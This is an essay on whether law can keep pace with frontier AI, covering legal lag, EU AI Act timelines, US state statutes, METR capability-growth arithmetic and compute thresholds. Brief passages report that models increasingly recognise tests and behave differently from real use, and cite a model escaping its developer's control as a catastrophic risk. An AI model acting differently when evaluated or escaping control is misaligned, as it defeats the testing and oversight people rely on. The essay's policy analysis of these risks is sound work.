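# What Effective Legal Control of AI Would Require

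## What it means for law to keep pace with AI

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules, court judgments and orders to individual companies. Much of the newest law concerns general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that trains a model is its developer, or "provider" in the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to define which models a law covers.

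Frontier models gain new abilities within months. A legislature commonly needs years to pass a statute, and companies then get more time before they must comply. Law can still keep pace without a new statute for every model, as long as it takes effect before AI causes irreparable damage.

### Legal control and law on the books

Legal control exists when binding duties change what developers do before harm becomes irreversible. Passing a statute does not guarantee this, because the statute may require only what developers already do, or create a duty that nobody checks. Even sincere voluntary promises do not count, because a company can drop them when a competitor pulls ahead. Compensation after a disaster counts only to the extent that the prospect of paying it makes developers more careful beforehand.

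In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the legal scholar Julia Black describes an account of control from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems. On this account, controlling a system means keeping it within a preferred subset of its possible states, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. This requires the ability to set a standard, gather information and modify behaviour, and there is no control if any of the three is missing. Black did not make this test part of her definition of regulation, because regulation that fails is still regulation. She defines regulation as a deliberate, sustained effort to change how others behave, measured against a stated standard or aim. An AI statute can therefore count as regulation from the start, but judging whether it amounts to control requires evidence.

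*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a quota system for English sea fishing with clear legal limits on the catch and penalties for exceeding them. Boats could land fish at a great many places, inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and the system relied on fishers' own reports, which extensively understated the catch. In a 2003 review, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, said the number of undetected offences was impossible to determine. Despite the limits and penalties, nobody could tell whether the law was protecting the fish, because there was no reliable information.

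### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the idea to a 2011 argument by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Legislators tend to write laws for existing technology as if it would not change. Institutions also adapt slowly, because legislatures deadlock, agencies must produce ever more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow precedent and take years over a single case. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant added that regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy and autonomy.

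Legal lag is the time between a change in what AI can do and the first enforceable legal response to it. The US antitrust case against Microsoft involved a similar delay. When a federal appeals court ruled in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, and the judges remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. They had to consider remedies for software that was already obsolete.

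Even a legislature that acted very quickly would face a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, people know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

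The motor car fits the pattern. In July 1908, according to Hansard (1908), the official record of the British Parliament, a member of the House of Commons asked about the danger to health from dust and the cost of road repairs, which had risen by as much as 60 per cent in some counties. Later that month, a speaker in the House of Lords regretted the effect of cars on horse-breeding (Hansard, 1908). These worries were reasonable, but a more lasting harm took decades to find. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recounts that the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s. By then millions of cars were on the road, and the industries and habits built around them made control much harder.

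A faster legislature would shorten the legal lag but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know what to forbid. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

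The dilemma is less binding than its starkest form suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm through old and well-understood mechanisms, such as a known pollutant. The article also counts civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge thought the clearest case of his dilemma, among the successes of risk management, along with aviation. Regulators and operators never fully knew the risks, but control was easier because the number of facilities was limited, the operators were technically competent, there was room for several layers of safety equipment, and there was broad political agreement that strict control was necessary. To get around the dilemma, Collingridge himself recommended keeping options open, so that society does not come to depend on one technology, and choosing designs that tolerate error.

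### Why AI strains law more than most technologies do

AI has some of the advantages that made aviation governable and lacks others. The most obvious difficulty is that AI has so many uses. A regulator of aircraft knows what an aircraft is for, but the same AI model can draft a letter, write software and help someone attack a computer network. The EU faced this problem while drafting the AI Act. As Verfassungsblog recounts, the European Commission's 2021 proposal addressed systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators spent the final weeks of 2023 arguing over whether and how to include the models behind such products. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies that have no firm boundary because a single name covers many different activities. Rules for such technologies easily catch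 harmless activity and miss dangerous activity, and small technical changes can move a product in or out of their scope.

An agency that spends a year studying one AI model will finish after several successors have replaced it. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation* noted that OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a stronger model, GPT-4, after only four months. Developers have since shortened the intervals between releases.

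Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, which makes them easier for a regulator to watch. But those companies also employ most of the people who understand the models, so the regulator depends on them for its knowledge. The companies also have bargaining power. In May 2023, as Brookings recounts, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create a licensing agency for advanced AI. Nine days later he warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's pending rules.

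AI differs most sharply from older engineered products in that developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training. An engineer can calculate from the drawings how much load a bridge will carry, but no comparable calculation shows whether a model will be able to help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. A law that requires developers to disclose what they know will not reveal capabilities their tests have missed.

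Finally, copying a trained model costs almost nothing. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run it. A regulator cannot recall those copies as it might recall a defective car. Theft of an unpublished model would have a similar effect. Legal controls that apply before release are therefore unusually important for AI.

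### The case for a law that does not chase

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem is the wrong thing to worry about, and that law should not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for legal restraint, claiming that general and stable law adapts well enough as judges apply it to new cases. It also argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

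This is persuasive for much of what people do with AI. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that existing laws had no AI exemption, and Brookings treats the enforcement of existing statutes against familiar abuses as a model for wider AI oversight. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered a loss and sued, which works if money or an injunction can repair the loss. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about pollution, where control has tended to lag and then catch up. It counts this as success only if nature can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The dispute over restraint is therefore largely about how much of the harm from AI would be reversible, and the case for acting in advance is strongest for the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

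### The regulator's cycle and the seven conditions

Regulators must act in advance repeatedly. Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting undesirable behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing the result and modifying the approach. For AI, these reduce to a cycle of four steps in which the regulator notices a new capability or a breach, decides whether and how to respond, applies the response to the developer, and revises the rules based on the results. The steps affect one another. For example, Baldwin and Black note that frequent prosecution can alienate companies and cut off the information on which detection depends.

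Seven conditions follow from what each step needs.

1. *Coverage.* A regulator can act only on models and companies that the law reaches. The fact that brings them under a duty is the trigger, which may be training compute, revenue, capability or release. A trigger that depends on release misses internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it to the public.
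2. *Information.* To notice a danger, the regulator has to learn what developers have built and how it behaves. It can rely on company reports, employees who come forward, its own tests, or an independent verifier, a private body that tests or audits models under public rules.
3. *Capacity.* Deciding takes people who can interpret a test result, question a developer's account of it and reach a judgment while the model in question is still current.
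4. *Revisable rules.* Revision has to be possible without a new statute each time. In the EU the Commission may adopt a delegated act, a rule made under powers that a statute has already granted. A code of practice, which sets out how to meet a legal duty, can also change faster than the law itself.
5. *Power to stop.* If a model is dangerous, a report about it protects nobody. The regulator needs authority to issue a halt order, a binding order to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.
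6. *Deterrence.* No agency can inspect everything, so most compliance has to come from developers who expect a violation to cost them more than obedience. A small fine in a very profitable market is just another expense.
7. *Enough time.* Noticing, deciding and acting must together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. Where the regulator cannot speed up enough, the remaining course is a pacing measure, a rule or commitment that limits how fast AI capabilities grow.

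If one condition fails, the others can become ineffective, because each depends on the others. For example, a regulator cannot halt a model it has never heard of, however strong its legal power to do so. All seven conditions also need political support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the ability to build that support as part of the capacity to control a technology, alongside legal authority and technical competence.

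### The laws now in place

As of December 2026, developers of frontier models are subject to several bodies of law in Europe and the United States. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to the risk of particular uses and adds separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models.

Three US states have statutes on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act impose transparency duties on large developers. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to the other two, except that it requires outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*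 (2026) explains that the auditors will check each year whether leading developers follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties from a model that helps build weapons or escapes its developer's control. The Illinois act has a phase-in period between its adoption and the dates its duties apply. Protections for whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

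Congress has passed no comparable statute. The federal government has instead used executive orders, which are the president's directions to federal agencies, and export controls, which are rules on what technology may go to foreign countries or persons. In June 2026, it used export controls to make a developer withdraw two models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the government.

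## Measuring how far the law is behind

Whether the law has enough time to act depends on how long a legal response takes and how quickly AI changes in the meantime. Official records give fairly exact figures for the length of legal responses. Tracking how quickly AI changes requires a measure of its capability, and the best available measure has serious limits.

### The stages of legal lag

Legal lag has six stages. Officials first learn that AI can do something new, then decide whether it calls for law. Drafting, adoption and a phase-in period follow. The sixth stage lasts until a regulator first enforces the law. Strictly, legal lag ends once enforcement is possible, but the wait for a first case still matters because until then developers can only guess the penalty for a violation.

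Different remedies shorten different stages. More testing staff would speed up detection but not the passage of a stalled bill. A government can skip drafting and adoption by using powers it already holds, as the United States did when it turned to export controls in June 2026.

The EU's AI Act is a well-documented example. The European Commission set out its options in a white paper in February 2020 and published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The Commission could not enforce the duties for models until August 2026.

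The duties for high-risk systems will take longer still, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems covered by EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

| Stage of the AI Act | Start | End | Months |
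|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | February 2020 | April 2021 | 14 |
| Adoption and entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| Phase-in: banned practices | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 |
| Phase-in: duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 |
| Wait for power to enforce those duties | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 |
| Phase-in: high-risk systems, listed uses | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 |
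| Phase-in: high-risk systems, regulated products | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 |

How long the law lagged depends on a judgment about which change in AI should have prompted a response. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and the Commission gained power to enforce rules on the models behind such products 44 months later. But OpenAI had published GPT-3, an earlier model that could already write, translate and answer questions, in mid-2020. Measured from then, the lag was about six years.

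The AI Act was slow by EU standards. In the European Parliament's 2014–2019 term, laws agreed at first reading took about 18 months on average from proposal to adoption, roughly half as long as the AI Act took. US agencies are often slower, even though they act under existing statutes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard.

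Regulators can take their first enforcement action fairly soon after a duty applies. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied from May 2018, and the French regulator fined Google 50 million euros under it eight months later. Most of the delay in these examples came earlier, while lawmakers wrote and adopted the rules and then gave companies time to prepare.

### How fast the models change

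METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes a measure of AI capability with a known growth rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve on which the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success.

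A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

METR released its first set of these measurements in March 2025, when the leading model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

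### The arithmetic of delay

If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a legal lag of L months. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take effect after 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^5, or 32, before those provisions applied. The outside audits that Illinois requires also begin about 18 months after the state passed its act.

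METR's measurements have already risen by roughly a factor of 32, from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, although METR changed its tasks in between. A legislature that passed a law in early 2025 with an 18-month phase-in would have written it for models that could do less than an hour's work. The law would have taken effect when the best models could do about a day's work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as these examples show.

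| Delay | Growth if D = 3.6 months | Growth if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (AI Act bans) | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months (draft SAFE AI Act) | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months (enforcement of AI Act model duties) | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 39 months (adoption of the AI Act) | 1,800-fold | 48-fold |

The last column is closer to what happened during the adoption of the AI Act, since most of those 39 months fell in the period of slower growth. The 1,800-fold figure would apply to a future law that took as long to adopt, but only if the present trend held throughout, and nobody has good reason to be sure that it will.

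The same formula can be used to calculate how often a rule needs revision. A rule that remains suitable until the measure has grown by a factor of M lasts D × log2(M) months. If M is 4, the rule lasts two doublings, or 7.2 months. If M is 10, it lasts about a year. A legislature that returns to a subject every three years would have to write rules that remained suitable after ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth.

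### How much weight the trend can bear

The doubling time seems to be the most reliable part of METR's results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. For an 18-month delay, changing the doubling time by up to 10 per cent either way would turn the factor of 32 into one between 23 and 47.

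The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error is the same for all models, it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, so the growth factors don't change. But it would matter for a law that set a threshold, such as a duty for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. At the present rate of growth, an error of that size would bring the duty into force about four months too early or too late.

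Measured human times are also scarcest for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had done the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts most doubt on comparisons with the years when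 models' horizons were in that range, which frontier models have now far exceeded.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. Extending the trend to 1 September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

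Part of the explanation is probably that METR's headline figure covers work a computer can check. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already warned in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

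A legislator should therefore treat 3.6 months as the pace of AI in software and similar work, and expect slower change in many other activities. The figure still matters for safety because computer attacks consist largely of software tasks with a checkable result, such as whether the attacker gets in.

### Capability, harm and the life of a rule

A legislature can use time horizons to estimate how far its picture of AI will be out of date when a law takes effect, but not how much damage will follow. A 32-fold longer horizon does not make a model 32 times as dangerous, because the danger depends on what people use the model for, what safeguards it has and how well its targets can defend themselves. Harm may stay low over many doublings of the horizon and then rise abruptly when a model first becomes good enough to complete the hardest step in making a weapon.

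Some rules stay up to date as capability grows. Duties to protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents work equally well for weak and strong models. In the formula, M is so large for these rules that they hardly ever need revision. A rule that prescribes a particular safety test has a much smaller M, because models may soon pass the test easily or recognise it. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties fall in between. For example, a company that screens job applicants by computer should check for discrimination whatever the time horizon of the underlying model, but the best way to check may change.

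When drafting a statute, lawmakers could use this arithmetic to estimate how much growth each provision would tolerate. They could then leave the provisions with a small M to a body that can revise them in time.

### What experts expected

European specialists expected law to fall behind even before the AI Act's duties began to apply. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi from mid-2024. In a Policy Delphi, experts answer several rounds of questions without knowing who else is taking part. The method aims to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas an ordinary Delphi study seeks consensus.

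The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, which covered the general outlook, and 19 answered the second, which covered specific policies. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5 and could explain their answers.

In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps, and 86 per cent considered this undesirable. Only 9 per cent thought it likely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years. The largest group, 43 per cent, chose the middle of the scale when asked whether the AI Act's approach of setting duties by risk would be future-proof.

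Respondents in the second round rated ways to keep the act up to date. Enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities ranked first, with 84 per cent calling them somewhat or very important. Updating the rules through delegated and implementing acts ranked second, at 78 per cent. A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies got 61 per cent, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, got 50 per cent. Four in five respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation.

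These are the opinions of a panel so small that each member accounts for about five percentage points. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, which may have made the panel friendlier to regulation. The study is therefore weak evidence of how large the lag will be, but it is more useful for showing where experts would put their effort. They cared more about what authorities do after a law is adopted than about how cleverly legislators draft it.

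### Indicators and scorecards

To measure lag directly, a government would have to record when it noticed each change in AI and when it acted. Liu proposes a way to do this for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The proposal mainly concerns jobs, but much of the method would suit frontier models.

Liu distinguishes three delays. Observational lag is the time until the use of a technology and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until support, such as retraining, reaches the workers or regions affected. A response counts as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is slightly looser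 than the definition of legal lag used here, because a formal review need not impose any duty.

Each delay has its own indicators. Those for observational lag include how often companies report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover. Coverage matters because a government may respond quickly to everything it can see and still miss most of what is happening.

Liu gives the example of a warehouse company that introduces mobile robots. A review might begin when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. Liu offers these thresholds only as examples, and nobody has tested them. A regulator of frontier models could similarly record the date a developer first observed a dangerous capability, the date it told the regulator and the date of any binding response. The first date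 is essential because METR's published trend covers only public models, so it cannot show how long a developer had been using a capability internally.

Two other projects from 2026 evaluate the content of AI policy. Prabhakar and colleagues compare seven countries and the EU. They score all official measures in each place, because a country without a single AI statute may still have many relevant rules. Their criteria include whether the measures address serious risks, whether the responsible institutions can carry them out, and what protection affected people receive. They cite the provision that supports each score. They state that they evaluate policy as written and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

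In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores how much a proposal emphasises safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They built it partly because policymakers had begun to ask commercial chatbots to score bills, and the answers varied with the model and the wording of the question. The tool shows which goals a bill favours, but does not assess whether the bill would work or is desirable.

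Neither project measures speed, so a country could score well for a law that takes effect three years too late. But Prabhakar and colleagues date each set of measures and use 15 August 2026 as the cutoff for their comparison. If someone repeated the exercise every six months, the changes in the scores would show how quickly each government revises its rules. Combining those changes with the kind of dates Liu wants governments to collect would come close to measuring legal lag.

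### Whether law lags at all

All of this assumes that law ought to change when technology does. One Delphi respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". This person thought law should set the values that new technology must conform to, and pointed to the GDPR and the AI Act, which avoid tying their rules to particular technologies. Another noted that courts can keep a law current by interpreting it according to its purpose.

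The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that technological change causes only a few kinds of legal problems. A new activity may need its own rule, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies. An old rule may also cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose. Any given invention leaves most law unaffected, so on this view it makes little sense to say that "the law" is behind, and it is more useful to ask which rules have one of these problems. The AI Act's first draft, for example, covered too little once general-purpose models became widespread.

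*Law Proofing the Future* treats slow regulation as a reason to write fewer technology-specific rules. US agencies must follow so many procedures to issue a rule that they often avoid issuing one, and existing rules go out of date, a problem lawyers call ossification.

General rules have a large M, which strengthens the case for them. Fraud law, for example, does not need revision every 7.2 months. However, general rules move some of the delay to the courts. A duty to take reasonable care never goes out of date, but a developer may not know what it requires until a judge has ruled on a similar case, which can take years. If the ossification argument is correct and agencies cannot update their rules, much of the pacing problem also remains, because any danger that needs a specific rule will not have a current one.

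Bennett Moses's approach seems the better guide. General law covers fraud and other familiar harms, but no general law clearly requires a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before release or to tell anyone about them.

### The value of waiting

A government that accepts the need for new rules may still do better to delay them. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that could build a factory now or next year has such an option, which is valuable because the company may learn something in the meantime. Regulators have a similar option, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility they would give up. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned in the United States, where more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it.

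An invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a rule costing 10 units would prevent a loss of 100 if it is. Acting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10 units on average. If a year's delay would reveal whether the danger is real, the government could pay for the rule only when needed. Waiting would then be better, because it would be worth 0.2 × (100 − 10), or 18 units on average.

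But the loss may happen during the year. If the danger is real and has a chance q of causing the loss before the rule is in place, waiting is worth only 18 × (1 − q). Waiting is still the better choice if q is below about 44 per cent. If the possible loss is 1,000 units, that limit falls to about 4 per cent. The case for waiting weakens quickly as the potential harm grows, unless someone can repair the harm afterwards.

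Legal lag makes q larger. An investor can exercise an option immediately, but a legislature that decides to act must still draft a law, adopt it and give companies time to comply. If evidence takes a year to arrive and the law then takes as long as the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, more than four years will pass in which the harm could occur.

The evidence also goes out of date, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Some lessons, such as how companies respond to incentives, will still apply, but measurements of what today's models can do may not.

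Delay can remove options as well as preserve them. Ojanen and colleagues report the concern that a market may settle into an unsafe state while governments wait, making later intervention harder. Also, once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can recall it.

Rinehart answers such worries by arguing that strong regulatory tools already exist and that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Detection is necessary, but for an irreversible harm it helps only if it gives someone with the power to act enough time to do so.

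### Rules that outlive their reasons

Acting early also carries risks, because mistakes can be hard to undo. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026), argues that restrictions based on speculation can prevent the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, so the uncertainty that justified them persists. Companies also build their systems around a rule, and those technical choices may remain after the rule is repealed. Established firms may benefit because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot.

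These are good reasons to be careful about rules that dictate how developers build their models. They are much weaker objections to a duty to report incidents, which leaves developers free to choose their designs and gives regulators more information.

The same engineer proposes an observatory with access to data and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough technical expertise to interpret them. It would pass its findings directly to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a use. Those bodies could then act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone came to harm.

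Such an observatory would need a statute. Without one, it could not compel a company to hand over data, and the bodies it reported to might have no authority to restrict anything. Legislators would have to grant those powers before they knew which danger would require them, because a law drafted after the first serious near miss might not take effect for years.

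## Choosing which models and companies the law covers

Lawmakers need criteria that cover dangerous models without burdening everyone who writes software. If the criteria are too narrow, a dangerous model could be exempt from every duty in the law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that overly broad criteria would subject fairly harmless models to unnecessary regulation.

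The main criteria a law could use to decide which models and companies it covers are training compute, a model's measured capability, how people use the model, and the size of the company behind it. Ideally, a criterion would be one that regulators can verify, that applies before any harm occurs, that developers can't easily avoid, and that stays accurate as the technology changes. None of the four does well in all of these respects.

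### Training compute

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to determine which models they cover. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, basic duties in the EU, such as technical documentation, begin at 10^23 operations. Heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, begin at 10^25. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26, ten times the EU's threshold for heavier duties.

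CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains why training compute is an attractive threshold. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. It can also apply early, since developers must budget for compute before training begins. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, even if they haven't finished it.

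All this worked best while developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, regulators could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict what a new model could do.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1 does better on many tasks when it uses more computation to answer. The same model can therefore become more capable without more training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.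 Bengio and colleagues also find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though larger training runs continue to help.

Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers now use models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether the computation for that should count. It is also unclear how to treat a training run that fails and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could cover different models. A developer near the threshold would prefer the counting method that kept it below.

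### When a model slips below the line

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but researchers disagree about how quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold reduction a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about tenfold, but individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes its method as quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates that the compute needed halves every two months.

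Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls k-fold a year. If a model took C operations to train and the legal threshold is T, a developer using the best methods available at the time can train an equally capable model below the threshold after log(C/T) / log(k) years. For a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, five times the state threshold, a tenfold yearly fall makes this log(5) / log(10), or 0.7 years. The table shows how long it takes before a new model of equal ability can be trained below each threshold.

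| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10^26 (US states) | Below 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

If the middle estimate is right, a law passed on the day this model came out could stop covering new models of the same ability by the time its duties began, after an 18-month compliance period.

The original model would still be above the threshold, and so would most of its successors, because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models. The successors that fall below it are likely to come from companies some way behind the frontier. Whether that matters depends on the type of danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, unless defences have improved. The risk of computer attacks may shrink, since defenders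 will have had time to use newer models to find and fix weaknesses.

A regulator could lower the threshold, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, the threshold would have to drop to 10^24 within two years to keep covering the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored computing clusters. If a single consumer chip were enough, regulating AI through compute would probably become unworkable.

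Computation keeps getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross any fixed computation threshold. The threshold can then cover ordinary models from companies far behind the frontier while missing a dangerous model trained with less computation.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do would be more direct. The EU already does this in part. Its test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on the capabilities that make frontier models risky, and update the definition as those capabilities change.

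A definition tied to the most advanced models keeps up with the frontier. But a model released two years from now that matched today's best could fall outside the definition because other models had become more capable, even though it could do just as much damage. For weapons and similar dangers, a fixed description of the harmful ability makes more sense.

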